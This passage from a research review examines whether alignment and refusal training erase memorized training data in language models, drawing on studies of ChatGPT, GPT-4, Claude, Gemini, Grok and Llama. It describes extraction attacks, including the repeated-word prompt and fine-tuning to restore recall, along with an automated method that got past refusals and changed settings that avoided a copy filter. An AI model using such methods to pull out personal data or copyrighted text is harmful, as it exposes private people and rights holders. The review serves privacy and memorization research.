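Eighteen of the 48 fine-tuned targets did not reveal their secrets in response to any of the 4,096 single prompts. Feng and Stiller acknowledge that they did not measure whether these models still held the secrets. At least one did. The secret that leaked only in the batched run also came out in the automated search, and a model could hardly have produced the same code out of 2⁸⁰ twice by chance.

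For the other 17, the model may have memorized the secret and refused every time, or it may never have memorized the secret well. The researchers trained the model on secrets and refusals together, so there is no earlier version of the same model to check. Measuring the exposure of each code, or fitting probes to the models' internal activations, could have helped distinguish the two explanations.

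The complete check also used only the most probable token at every step, so it could not detect leaks that appear only in occasional random samples. The refusing model in the earlier calculation could have shown no leaks in this check.

The results also may not fully extend to commercial models. The complete check covers only two models from one family and one training seed, and the full training settings are no longer available. More importantly, the models learned the secrets in fine-tuning, not pretraining. The secrets are stored in the small set of extra weights that also produces the refusals, so deleting those weights would delete both. A secret from pretraining is spread through the original weights, among everything else the model has learned, and refusal training might affect it differently.

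One study with a more realistic order of training suggests that memorized text persists through later training. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Gemini Nano-1, a small Google model, on computer code and then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback. They counted an example as memorized only if the model completed it almost exactly and a control model that had not trained on it did not. Most examples the model memorized during fine-tuning were still memorized after the reinforcement learning. However, the reinforcement learning rewarded good code suggestions, not refusals. It also penalized the model for moving far from its fine-tuned starting point, which probably helped preserve what it had memorized.

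### Refusal examples are training data too

Refusal training shows a model examples, and the model can memorize those too. Barbero and Gu studied this kind of memorization in OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published its training data, including 939,000 question-and-answer examples from alignment training. They had the 13-billion-weight version generate a million texts and compared each with the published examples.

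The amount of memorization found depended heavily on what counted as a match. Almost none of the texts passed a standard test of character-by-character similarity, but a test of similarity in meaning produced at least ten times as many matches. In one of these matches, the model reproduced an arithmetic problem and its worked solution but changed the incorrect multiple-choice answers.

Such a match was good enough for the researchers, who wanted to find out whether a competitor could copy valuable training data. When they trained a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 extracted examples, it did about as well as the original on most benchmarks, but clearly worse at following precise instructions. This kind of match is too loose for secrets, because a phone number with two wrong digits has not been extracted.

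Models also memorized questions, although the training taught them to predict only the answers. Barbero and Gu found that models repeated some questions word for word. They suggest that changing the weights to make an answer more likely can also make its question more likely, if both depend on the same weights in similar ways.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained on mathematics problems. The model reproduced some of its training problems exactly, and some were about a million times more probable than in the base model. Pappu and colleagues had found that the risk from reinforcement learning data was low, though it depended on the training settings. The two studies used different models and tests, so they don't directly contradict each other.

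Barbero and Gu mostly discuss examples from mathematics and reasoning, so it is an inference that models recite refusals in the same way. If they do, the wording of refusal examples matters, because each one contains the request even if it omits the secret. A developer who trained a model to refuse questions about particular people would add their names to the training data, along with the fact that someone wanted their details kept private.

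Training on pairs of answers could carry a greater risk, because a pair that contrasts a refusal with a disclosure might include the secret. Pappu and colleagues found that a model was more likely to repeat preference data when it was trained directly on the pairs than when the pairs were used only to train a separate scoring model. But training would push the model away from the disclosure, so this result does not show that the model would memorize it.

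A commercial model has also recited material from its alignment training. Willison (2025) reports in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* that Richard Weiss got Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to output a text of about 14,000 tokens describing the character and values that Anthropic wanted the model to have. Weiss generated one response ten times, and the only difference was a missing parenthetical. This consistency suggests memorization, but outsiders could not confirm it without access to the training data. Anthropic's Amanda Askell then said that the text was based on a real document the company had used to train Claude, and that most of the extracted versions were fairly faithful to it. Anthropic published a full version in January 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*).

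## Training data extracted from commercial chatbots

Feng and Stiller planted their own secrets, so they could check every reply against the right answer. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial chatbot, because its secrets come from training text that the developer keeps private. An outsider has to get the model to output some of that text and then show where it came from. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) did this on a large scale with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

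### Recognizing training data from the outside

The researchers first tried their method on nine open models with public training data. They gave each model random five-token snippets of Wikipedia, collected a billion tokens of output, and searched the training data for passages of at least 50 tokens that the model had copied exactly. To choose this threshold, they looked for overlaps in news articles too recent to be in the training data. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. Copied passages made up 0.16% to 1.44% of the open models' output.

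OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's training data, so the researchers built a substitute by merging four public training sets into nine terabytes of text, mostly from the web. If ChatGPT outputs a varied passage of 50 tokens that also appears in this text, the model almost certainly memorized it, either from the same source or from another copy.

The substitute collection misses many outputs that are on the web. When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs, they found 150 on the web, but only 70 were in their collection. The method also can't confirm a leak of anything that was never public. If ChatGPT had output a password from a private document, the search would have found no match, and the researchers would not have counted it as a leak. The study's totals are therefore lower bounds, and they leave out some of the most sensitive data a model could hold.

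### A chatbot that looked safe

In the test with Wikipedia snippets, ChatGPT seemed to have memorized almost nothing. Only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens it generated were in copied passages, a lower rate than for any other model in the study. The rate was at least 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a closely related OpenAI model that follows instructions but is not built for conversation. Either ChatGPT had memorized far less than that model, or its alignment training was suppressing what it had memorized.

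Nasr and colleagues then found that an odd, repetitive request could make ChatGPT drop its chat behavior and write text that resembled random web pages. Much of it was nonsense, but the model emitted training data about 150 times as often as before, and about three times as often as the Instruct model. For about $200, the researchers collected more than 10,000 different memorized passages. The longest was over 4,000 characters from a website's terms of service. Others included complete poems, paragraphs from novels and the abstract of a scientific paper.

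Nasr and colleagues had clearly not found everything, since over 93% of the passages appeared only once in the output. Under a standard rule, the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next find is new is roughly the number of passages seen exactly once divided by the total number of finds, including repeats. Here that chance is about 80%. Using a fuller version of this method, the researchers estimated that ChatGPT had memorized at least 1.5 million different 50-token sequences. They think the true number is far higher, because the method badly underestimated the total for an open model until they had much more data.

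### Personal details in the output

The researchers searched 15,000 of these outputs for personal details such as names, birthdays, social media handles, phone numbers and addresses. They looked up each one in their web collection, because a chatbot can easily invent a plausible phone number. They found confirmed personal details in 16.9% of the outputs. Among outputs that seemed to contain such details, 85.8% contained real ones. The details in the rest could not be confirmed, though some may have been real but missing from the collection.

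The revised version of the study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports a narrower count, in which automated tools found phone numbers or email addresses in 1,455 of 15,309 outputs (9.5%). It also raises the number of passages extracted for $200 to 27,171.

Some of the recovered strings were random, such as a Bitcoin address and web addresses containing long random codes. A model could not have guessed them, so they are the closest thing in the study to a leaked password. But they were public, and a Bitcoin address that its owner posts to receive payments may appear on many pages. The attacker also could not choose whose details came out, so the attack was better suited to collecting strangers' details in bulk than to looking up a particular person.

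### The same passages in two models

A smaller experiment provides the most direct evidence of suppression. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT, gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each, and had it write the rest. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of them exactly and came within a few tokens on another 4%, yet it had memorized all of them, because it had already produced them. The Instruct model completed 75% when given the same openings.

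The two models probably had different alignment training, so the passages they share most likely come from pretraining. The researchers suggest that this memorized text survived because pretraining lasts much longer than the training that follows it.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, it isn't a true before-and-after test, because OpenAI never released the base model and the Instruct model had itself been through some alignment training. Second, all 1,000 passages came from text that ChatGPT could still produce, so they could not include anything that alignment training had really removed. The experiment shows that a lot of memorized text survived, but not what share.

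### OpenAI's response

The researchers told OpenAI about the flaw on August 30, 2023, and gave the company 90 days to fix it before they published. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* then reported that ChatGPT was flagging requests to repeat a word forever as a violation of its terms of service. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Now Refuses To Repeat A Word Forever, Here's Why* reported that the chatbot also declined to carry them out. The visible fix for this way around refusals was therefore to refuse one more kind of request, and nothing about it suggests that OpenAI had changed what the model had memorized.

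In January 2024 OpenAI responded to a lawsuit in which the *New York Times* complained that ChatGPT reproduced its articles. Fortune (2024) reports that the company called such copying a "rare bug" that it was "working to drive to zero". OpenAI was referring to the lawsuit, not this study. For ordinary users, "rare" fits the 0.02% that Nasr and colleagues measured, but not what they extracted once the chat behavior had broken down.

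The repetitive request did not work on GPT-4, OpenAI's stronger model. On Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro it disrupted 44% of 3,750 replies, but these contained passages from only 23 training documents. A developer could reasonably have concluded that the problem was specific to one model.

### Extraction after fine-tuning

The 2025 version adds a test that does not depend on that quirk. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to continue text instead of chatting. Each model trained on 1,000 examples, either ordinary public documents or memorized passages from the earlier attack. They also fine-tuned the open model Llama 2 Chat the same way. They then gave each model 1,000 Wikipedia snippets and counted the outputs that contained a memorized passage.

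| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on public documents | Fine-tuned on extracted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.29% | 10.23% | 23.73% |
| GPT-4 | 0.97% | 11.49% | 20.46% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 3.71% |

Fine-tuning can also teach a model new text, so the researchers checked whether the models were repeating their fine-tuning examples. After training on the extracted passages, GPT-3.5 repeated none of them at the 50-token threshold. GPT-4 repeated 94 of its 195,382 different 50-token sequences, and these were meaningless lists of letters. Nearly everything in the last column must therefore have been in the models before fine-tuning. The whole procedure cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4.

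Fine-tuning restored most of the model's ability to reproduce text it had certainly memorized. The researchers gave fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models the openings of passages that ChatGPT had revealed earlier, but that they had kept out of the fine-tuning data. The models reproduced the next 50 tokens in over 75% of cases, about the same rate as the Instruct model in the earlier experiment. For excerpts from published books, the rate was about 4% for GPT-3.5 and 6% for GPT-4. These low figures are hard to interpret because nobody outside OpenAI knew how many of the excerpts were in the training data.

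Fine-tuning recovered very few personal details. GPT-3.5 produced four phone numbers or email addresses, in three outputs, and GPT-4 produced two. Both did so only after training on the extracted passages. The low counts may reflect the test more than the models, since a snippet of Wikipedia is more likely to lead to encyclopedic text than to someone's contact page. The large percentages in the table are therefore evidence about text in general, but only weak evidence about email addresses.

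The Llama 2 result is also less clear than the others. The base model produced memorized passages in 9.64% of outputs, compared with 3.71% for the chat version after fine-tuning. Nasr and colleagues take the gap as a sign that a stronger attack could recover more, but alignment training, or the fine-tuning itself, may have damaged some of the memorized text.

### Books from four models in 2025

Developers had had two years to improve their safeguards when Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the first sentence or so of a book and no other text from it, asked the model to continue, and then kept asking for more.

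The researchers allowed for small errors, because a model will make some over tens of thousands of words. They counted words that matched the book in the right order, but only in passages with at least 100 matching words and very short gaps. A summary or an imitation does not count. GPT-4.1, for example, scored zero on *A Game of Thrones* because it continued the book with the right characters and events but in different words.

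The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were as follows.

| Model | Refused at first | Share of book extracted | Longest passage | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | no | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

The researchers used an automated method to bypass the refusals of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which took 258 attempts, and GPT-4.1, which took 5,179. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without a bypass. Google's separate filter for copied text cut off some early Gemini runs until the researchers changed their settings.

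Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, but these were exceptions. The researchers tried 13 books, and most trials with copyrighted ones recovered 10% or less. As a negative control, they used a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models had finished training. None of the models could continue it, so the method does not produce matches for a book a model has never seen.

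Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the settings separately for each model and mostly reported the run that extracted the most text, so they warn against using the table to conclude that one model memorizes more than another. They do establish memorization, because a model cannot write 6,000 words of a particular novel nearly word for word unless its weights hold that text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a working refusal, but its weights still held the text.

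### Attacks that recover almost nothing

Other researchers have had much less success with aligned models. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) tried several older attacks and a new one of their own on three aligned Llama models. They generated 500 outputs with each method and searched public training sets for matches. The table shows the percentage of outputs that contained a memorized passage of 50 tokens.

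| Method | Llama 2 Chat 70B | Llama 3 Instruct 70B | Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive requests | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wikipedia snippets | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on public text | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| New method, exact match | 3.0% | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| New method, up to 10 tokens wrong | 8.6% | 18.8% | 10.6% |

A result of 0.2% is one output out of 500. The request that had extracted training data from ChatGPT in 2023 recovered nothing, and the older fine-tuning attack recovered very little.

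The new method is based on how Llama 2's base model behaved when it broke off from a repetitive task. It sometimes produced memorized text and sometimes nonsense, and the memorized text came after a stretch in which the model was very uncertain about each next token. Ko and colleagues therefore designed inputs to create that uncertainty, and also fine-tuned the aligned models to weaken their chat behavior. The method requires access to the weights. The larger percentages in the last row come from allowing ten wrong tokens in 50, which is too loose a match for a secret.

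These results are evidence that alignment training makes extraction harder, even for someone who has the weights. With the new method, 22.2% of outputs from Llama 2's base model contained an exact match without fine-tuning, compared with only 3.0% from the chat version after fine-tuning. As with the similar gap Nasr and colleagues found, some of the memorized text may be gone, or the attack may still be too weak to reach it.

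### What a failed attack can tell us

An attack can fail because the model never memorized the text, because later training removed it, or because the attack did not elicit it. To tell these apart, a tester needs to know how often the attack succeeds on text that the model has definitely memorized.

The 1,000 passages from ChatGPT provide such a check. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot has memorized a certain passage, and then runs the standard completion test, which finds 3.5% of memorized passages. If the test fails, the probability that the passage is memorized becomes

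(0.5 × 0.965) / (0.5 × 0.965 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 49%.

The auditor has learned almost nothing from this failure. If the test could find 75% of memorized passages, as it did in the Instruct model, the same failure would lower the probability of memorization to 20%. The calculation assumes that the test never succeeds on text the model has not memorized, and that the passage is about as easy to extract as those 1,000.

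Extraction is incomplete even without alignment training. Nasr and colleagues generated several hundred billion tokens from GPT-Neo 6B, an open model that doesn't refuse requests, and recovered only 1,799 of 5,010 passages that an earlier completion test had shown to be memorized. They also recovered 618 passages that the test had missed.

A low extraction result can depend heavily on the procedure, as GPT-4.1's 4.0% did. The model produced about 3,200 words of *Harry Potter*, then refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues extracted more of the books they tested when they started again from the first sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals, since the model sometimes refused a request and later complied with the same one. The second procedure's prompts included more of each book's text, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the 4.0%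 clearly reflected where GPT-4.1 refused rather than how much it had memorized.

Ahmed and colleagues note that developers commonly use the standard completion test to measure memorization in the reports that accompany new models. On ChatGPT, that test missed more than nine in ten of the passages the model was known to have memorized. A low score is therefore much stronger evidence of little memorization if the developer tested the base model rather than the finished chatbot. A system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's risks and test results, is informative about memorization only if the developer specifies which version it tested.

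But if every failed extraction were taken as a sign that the attack was too weak, no evidence could show that a model had not memorized something. A failure is stronger evidence against memorization when the tester has the weights, tries several strong methods and shows that they work on other memorized text.

### From famous books to a secret that appears once

*Harry Potter* is close to the best case for extraction. Ahmed and colleagues chose most of their books because an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, had already memorized them heavily, and popular novels appear on the web in many copies and quotations. They also tried some less famous books, including Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*, for which extraction got no further than the first step with any of the four models. That book was in a widely shared collection of pirated books, but outsiders don't know whether these models were trained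 on the collection, so the book may have appeared in their training data rarely or not at all.

The ChatGPT results are also skewed toward text that has many copies. In GPT-Neo 6B, passages that occurred often in the training data were easier to extract. The method of confirming matches adds to the skew, since a passage that appears on many web pages is more likely to be in the researchers' collection. A password from a single obscure page is less likely to be extracted, and less likely to be recognized if it is. In experiments with Hubble models, a single copy of a biography likewise left almost no measurable trace.

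A secret that appears once in the training data may be used in training more than once, because good text is scarce and developers sometimes train on the same text repeatedly. Nasr and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did this with ChatGPT. They tested open models trained with a known number of passes over the data, up to 44, and could extract a larger share of the data from models trained with more passes. For a person whose phone number is on one web page, the number of passes may matter as much as the number of copies, and companies rarely disclose how many passes they make.

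Someone looking for a particular secret also needs a way to prompt the model for it. Anyone can prompt for a novel with its first sentence, but doing the same for an access code requires the text that came just before it in the original document, which a stranger usually doesn't have. The 2023 attack needed no such text, but the attacker could not choose which memorized text the model would output.

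All this makes it unlikely that a commercial chatbot has memorized most secrets that appear only once in the training data, and difficult for a stranger to extract the few it has. But it doesn't make refusal training any better at removing them. A weakly memorized secret might be easier to erase than a famous novel, or it might survive just as well and be harder to find. Commercial chatbots are poorly suited to settling this question because outsiders can't compare the same model before and after its alignment training.

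## Llama 3.1 before alignment, after it and after fine-tuning

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion weights, both before and after alignment training, so outsiders can compare the two versions, which they can't do with a commercial chatbot. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) measured how much text from published books the model could reproduce as a base model, after alignment training, and after further fine-tuning on another author's novels.

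Liu and colleagues measure coverage, the percentage of a book's words that appear in matching runs of text somewhere in the model's outputs. The base model reached 92.0%. After alignment training, coverage was between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book. After fine-tuning, it was between 49.7% and 80.3%. Two French novels followed the same pattern. The fine-tuning data did not include the tested books, so it could not have supplied their text. If these numbers are taken at face value, alignment training suppressed most of the model's recall but removed much less of the text. However, the coverage score is unusual, and Liu and colleagues leave out some details of the Llama test.

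### How the coverage score works

Liu and colleagues used the same score in their main experiments, on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese open model DeepSeek-V3.1. For each book, the procedure was as follows:

1. The researchers cut the book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words.
2. GPT-4o wrote a summary of each excerpt, about half as long, that followed the order of the original sentences.
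3. The model under test received the summary, the author's name and a word count, and wrote a passage to fit. It did this 100 times for each excerpt.
4. Software compared every output with the whole book and marked each run of five or more words that appeared in both.
5. The software then unmarked any stretch of five or more words that was also in the prompt. It kept the rest of the run only if at least five words remained.
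6. Coverage is the number of words in the book marked at least once, divided by the total number of words in the book.

A book with 300 excerpts produces 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book contains. The software marks a word if it is part of a match in any of those outputs. Cooper points out that if a phrase occurs six times in the book and the model writes it once, the software marks all six. A model can therefore reach 80% coverage without writing 80% of the book in order. The matching pieces are scattered among other text, and only someone with a copy of the book could find them and put them in sequence.

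Liu and colleagues also report the longest match in a single output, which is much easier to interpret.

### What is missing from the Llama test

Liu and colleagues don't state which prompts they gave the three versions of Llama, or how many books they tested. The prompts matter most for the base model, which does not reliably follow instructions. If the researchers gave the base model passages from the book to continue but gave the aligned model summaries to expand, the change of prompt caused some of the fall from 92.0%. The later rise is more reliable evidence, because the aligned and fine-tuned versions can both follow an instruction to expand a summary.

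The longest stretch reported for the base model is 2,680 words, but we can't tell from this figure which prompts the model received. In the main experiments, the longest match in any single output was 467 words, since the outputs were only about as long as an excerpt. The researchers got stretches of up to 3,761 words by joining overlapping matches from different outputs. The 2,680 words may also be a joined stretch, or the base model may have written a much longer text than the other models did.

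### Novels and synthetic stories

The main experiments include no base models, but they do more to test why fine-tuning restores recall. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had an average coverage of 7.36% across 81 books, and its longest match was 26 words. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned all three models to expand summaries into passages from Haruki Murakami's novels, and tested them on 51 books by 32 other authors, where average coverage was 48.54%. Five other randomly chosen pairs of a training author and a test author gave nearly the same results, so the effect was not specific to Murakami.

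To check whether the models had simply learned to turn a summary into prose, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with two other sets of texts and tested the models on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, restored about as much recall as training on Murakami's had. Training on 5,736 short stories written by a GPT model and attributed to an invented author restored far less, even though the task and the number of examples were the same as with Murakami.

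| Model | Coverage after Murakami | Longest match | Coverage after synthetic stories | Longest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.3% | 425 words | 19.4% | 18 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.8% | 326 words | 28.2% | 64 words |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 50.6% | 244 words | 20.3% | 90 words |

The synthetic-story control is the most informative in the paper, because it shows that learning the task is not enough to explain the long matches. Liu and colleagues describe its result as near-zero extraction. That description fits GPT-4o, whose longest match was 18 words both before and after training on the stories, but not the other two models, which produced matches of 64 and 90 words. The usual minimum for a claim of extraction is about 37 words, so even training on synthetic stories seems to have brought out a little memorized text.

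### The authors' explanation

Liu and colleagues conclude that the books were in the weights from pretraining and that fine-tuning made them accessible again. They think this works only if the fine-tuning text overlaps with the pretraining data, as Woolf's and Murakami's novels probably do and newly generated stories do not. They also suggest that models store memorized passages in groups linked by meaning, so training a model to recall one author's text makes other authors' text easier to recall.

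Their evidence for such links is that the fine-tuned models often recited the wrong part of a book. About 40% of GPT-4o's distinct matches longer than 20 words appeared at least once in response to the summary of a different excerpt, compared with 21% for Gemini and 14% for DeepSeek. The recited excerpt was among the 10% of excerpts in the book closest in meaning to the summary 42.5% of the time, compared with 9.7% for excerpts chosen at random. In one case, DeepSeek received a summary of a discussion of dignity in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day* and recited about 150 words on the same subject from eight excerpts later.

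These results fit the idea of reopened access, but they do not show what fine-tuning changed inside the models. The control with synthetic stories also does not rule out Cooper's suggestion that training on real literary prose might make a model better at turning a detailed summary into the kind of sentences real books contain, with or without memorization. Woolf's novels differ from the synthetic stories in two ways, since they are human literature and were probably in the pretraining data. Fine-tuning on novels published after the models were trained would separate these two factors. A better style could explain many short matches but not a 425-word one.

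### Cooper's objections

Cooper published a critique of an earlier version of the paper in September 2026, after people involved in copyright lawsuits asked about using the paper as evidence. Cooper accepts the longest matches as genuine extraction and considers it well established that fine-tuning can bring out previously memorized text. But Cooper rejects the coverage score as a measure of memorization, for three main reasons.

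The first reason is that a model that writes good English could easily produce a five-word phrase from a book, such as "two cups on the table", without having memorized the book. The software also splits words at apostrophes, so "don't" counts as two words and some five-word matches are shorter than they sound. In 24 of the 243 book-model pairs, coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no output had a match longer than 20 words with the excerpt it was based on.

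Cooper also objects that the summaries can leak the text. They contain the characters, the events, their order and some of the original wording. In Cooper's invented example, a summary mentions Frodo and his companion Sam, who decide "to go down to the marsh". A model could then write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which matches eight words of the imaginary book. The software would count all eight, because no five consecutive words of the sentence appear in the summary. The risk was greatest for GPT-4o, whose additional instructions were to use every sentence of the summary in order and omit no detail.

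The third objection is that the paper had no suitable negative control. Liu and colleagues varied the fine-tuning data but did not run the procedure on books that the models could not have memorized, so it is unknown how much coverage such a book would get.

Cooper also estimates that generating the GPT-4o outputs alone cost about $11,500, and adds that the procedure requires a copy of the book to make the summaries. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone would use the procedure instead of buying books, but they have little bearing on whether the weights contain the text.

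### What a negative control measures

Cooper is also the lead author of *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, July 2026), a paper on how to run such controls. It begins with a deliberately absurd test, which is to put a passage in the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. A model will reproduce training text almost perfectly this way, but it does equally well on text it has never seen, so its success is no evidence of memorization.

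A less obvious example comes from an earlier method, which searches for an unusual prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence. It counts the sentence as memorized if the prompt is shorter. The method finds a shorter prompt for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. But Cooper and colleagues also found one for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended. The model may well have memorized the Gretzky line, but this method can't show that it did.

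Their solution is to run the same procedure on the passage in question and on many similar passages that the model never saw, and to compare the scores. With N unseen passages as controls, they calculate

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

With 999 controls, p is 1/1,000 if none scores as high as the passage, and 50/1,000, or 5%, if 49 do. An unseen passage chosen in the same way as the controls is equally likely to have any rank among them, so a tester who accepts only passages with p at or below 0.001 will wrongly accept about one unseen passage in a thousand. This error rate depends on the controls being unseen and similar to the passage in subject, format and length.

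The researchers applied this to the 32-billion-weight version of OLMo 2. They compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the model's training cutoff with 5,000 from after it. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and had to continue it exactly.

| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

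False positives could account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions with 10-token continuations, but they almost disappeared with 50-token continuations, where the only match among the controls was text that the model had in fact seen. Ten tokens is about seven words, which is longer than the minimum in the coverage score. These rates don't apply directly to Liu and colleagues' experiments, which used different prompts. But those experiments gave each model 100 attempts per excerpt and accepted matches from anywhere in the book, which makes chance matches more likely.

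Cooper and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 base models, including the 70-billion-weight version, by pairing each book with one the same author published after the model's training cutoff. They removed quotations of older material from the newer books. For example, Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". The researchers then calculated the probability of every 50-token passage given the text just before it. They counted a passage from the older book as memorized if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage in the newer book.

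By this standard, the 70-billion-weight model had memorized 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) and more than two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%). Only one passage from a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, met the standard. Compared with the coverage score, these results are much better evidence that a Llama base model contains large parts of some books, and they come from a smaller model than the one Liu and colleagues tested.

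The same experiment shows that extraction can miss most of the text a model has memorized. The highest cutoff was a probability of 10⁻²¹, and a passage with that probability would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing once. The model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book could be extracted word for word with a more realistic limit of 100,000 attempts per passage. These results are for base models. Running the same test on the aligned and fine-tuned versions of Llama would show whether each kind of training changed the probabilities of the text itself, and would avoid most of the problems with the coverage score.

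### What the newer version of the paper adds

The current version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* doesn't mention Cooper's critique, but it includes material relevant to each objection. Two new controls measure how much coverage unrelated books produce. Coverage averaged 0.90% when Liu and colleagues compared pairs of unrelated published books, and 11.10% when they compared one book with the outputs that fine-tuned models had written for a different book. Both controls used books from the tests in which models were fine-tuned and tested on the same author, where coverage averaged 35.24%.

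Chance matches therefore can't explain most of the coverage, but they are far from negligible. Aligned GPT-4o's average of 7.36% is below the 11.10% for unrelated books, so it is not evidence of recall. Llama's lowest score after alignment training, 10.5%, is also close to 11.10%, although the unrelated-book controls used other models.

These controls don't test for leaks from the summaries, because the summaries described a different book from the one being matched. Liu and colleagues tested for leaks separately. Across 73,170 pairs of excerpt and model, they found almost no correlation between how closely a summary resembled its excerpt and the length of the longest match. This is good evidence that leaks did not produce the long matches, as is the fact that many of those matches came from excerpts the prompt had not summarized. The correlation result is weaker evidence about five-word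 matches, which the test did not count. GPT-4o wrote all the summaries to the same instructions, so the test can't show what would happen with much vaguer summaries. The experiment Cooper asked for, with books published after the models' training, is still missing.

The new version also breaks coverage down by match length. In the tests on other authors' books, matches of 50 words or more account for 5.6% of coverage. Average coverage was 48.54%, so these matches make up a little under 3% of a typical book. Some matches of 37 to 49 words would also meet the usual standard for evidence, so the share that qualifies is somewhat higher, but most of the coverage comes from short matches.

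The average hides large differences between books. The table shows GPT-4o's results after fine-tuning on Murakami's novels.

| Book | Coverage before | Coverage after | Longest match in one output | Matches over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Hunger Games* | 9.8% | 79.2% | 467 words | 485 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 10.8% | 69.2% | 444 words | 1,256 |
| *The Client* | 7.7% | 47.2% | 20 words | 0 |
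| *Exhalation* | 4.1% | 34.1% | 19 words | 0 |
| *Human Acts* | 6.3% | 25.4% | 15 words | 0 |

The weights almost certainly hold long passages of *The Hunger Games* and *A Game of Thrones* that the aligned model did not produce. For John Grisham's *The Client*, coverage rose sixfold, but no match was longer than 20 words. The model may have memorized parts of that book too, but the increase could also come from better imitation of popular fiction combined with hints from the summaries. Books with more Goodreads ratings generally had higher coverage, so the best evidence comes from very famous books, as it did in the extraction studies on commercial chatbots.

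Coverage doesn't measure how much of a book a model memorized, so it can't support the claim that a model memorized 85% or 90% of one. The evidence does support the claim that fine-tuning on one author's novels can bring out long passages from another's, which is more important for privacy. The direction of the Llama comparison is credible, especially since the separate study with matched books found so much memorized text in a smaller Llama base model, but the size of the recovery is much less certain. The lowest coverage after fine-tuning, 49.7%, is close to what GPT-4o reached on *The Client* with short matches alone, while the highest, 80.3%, is more like the result for *The Hunger Games*. The comparison also doesn't show that alignment training removed no text.

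### Text hidden without a refusal

Liu and colleagues report that all three commercial models refuse direct requests for long passages from copyrighted books. But in the aligned GPT-4o outputs they print, the model accepted the task and wrote a passage with the right characters and events in different words. For the opening of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, it kept the old house, the elderly actresses and the mouse circus but replaced Gaiman's plain sentences with long, ornate ones. After fine-tuning, coverage of *Coraline* rose from 7.9% to 91.9%, and the longest match was 394 words.

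The model was already starting to answer, but it was very unlikely to produce the exact text once it did. Fine-tuning raised this probability, the second factor in the earlier product, so the low value had not meant that the text was gone. An auditor who counted only refusals would have missed this kind of suppression, and one who saw the model answer willingly without copying the text might have concluded that it had memorized nothing.

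A model can't paraphrase a phone number. If asked to write a memo that contained one, it might omit the number or invent another, and the answer would look cooperative either way. The prompts in these experiments described a passage without quoting its opening words, which the usual completion test requires. If such prompts could also extract short secrets, a person who knew roughly what a document was about could prompt for the secrets in it without having any of its text. The results for novels don't establish whether this would work, because a random string, unlike a long passage, gives a model almost no cues to what comes next. An experiment with email addresses from the Enron messages comes closer to testing this.

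## Enron email addresses that return after unrelated training

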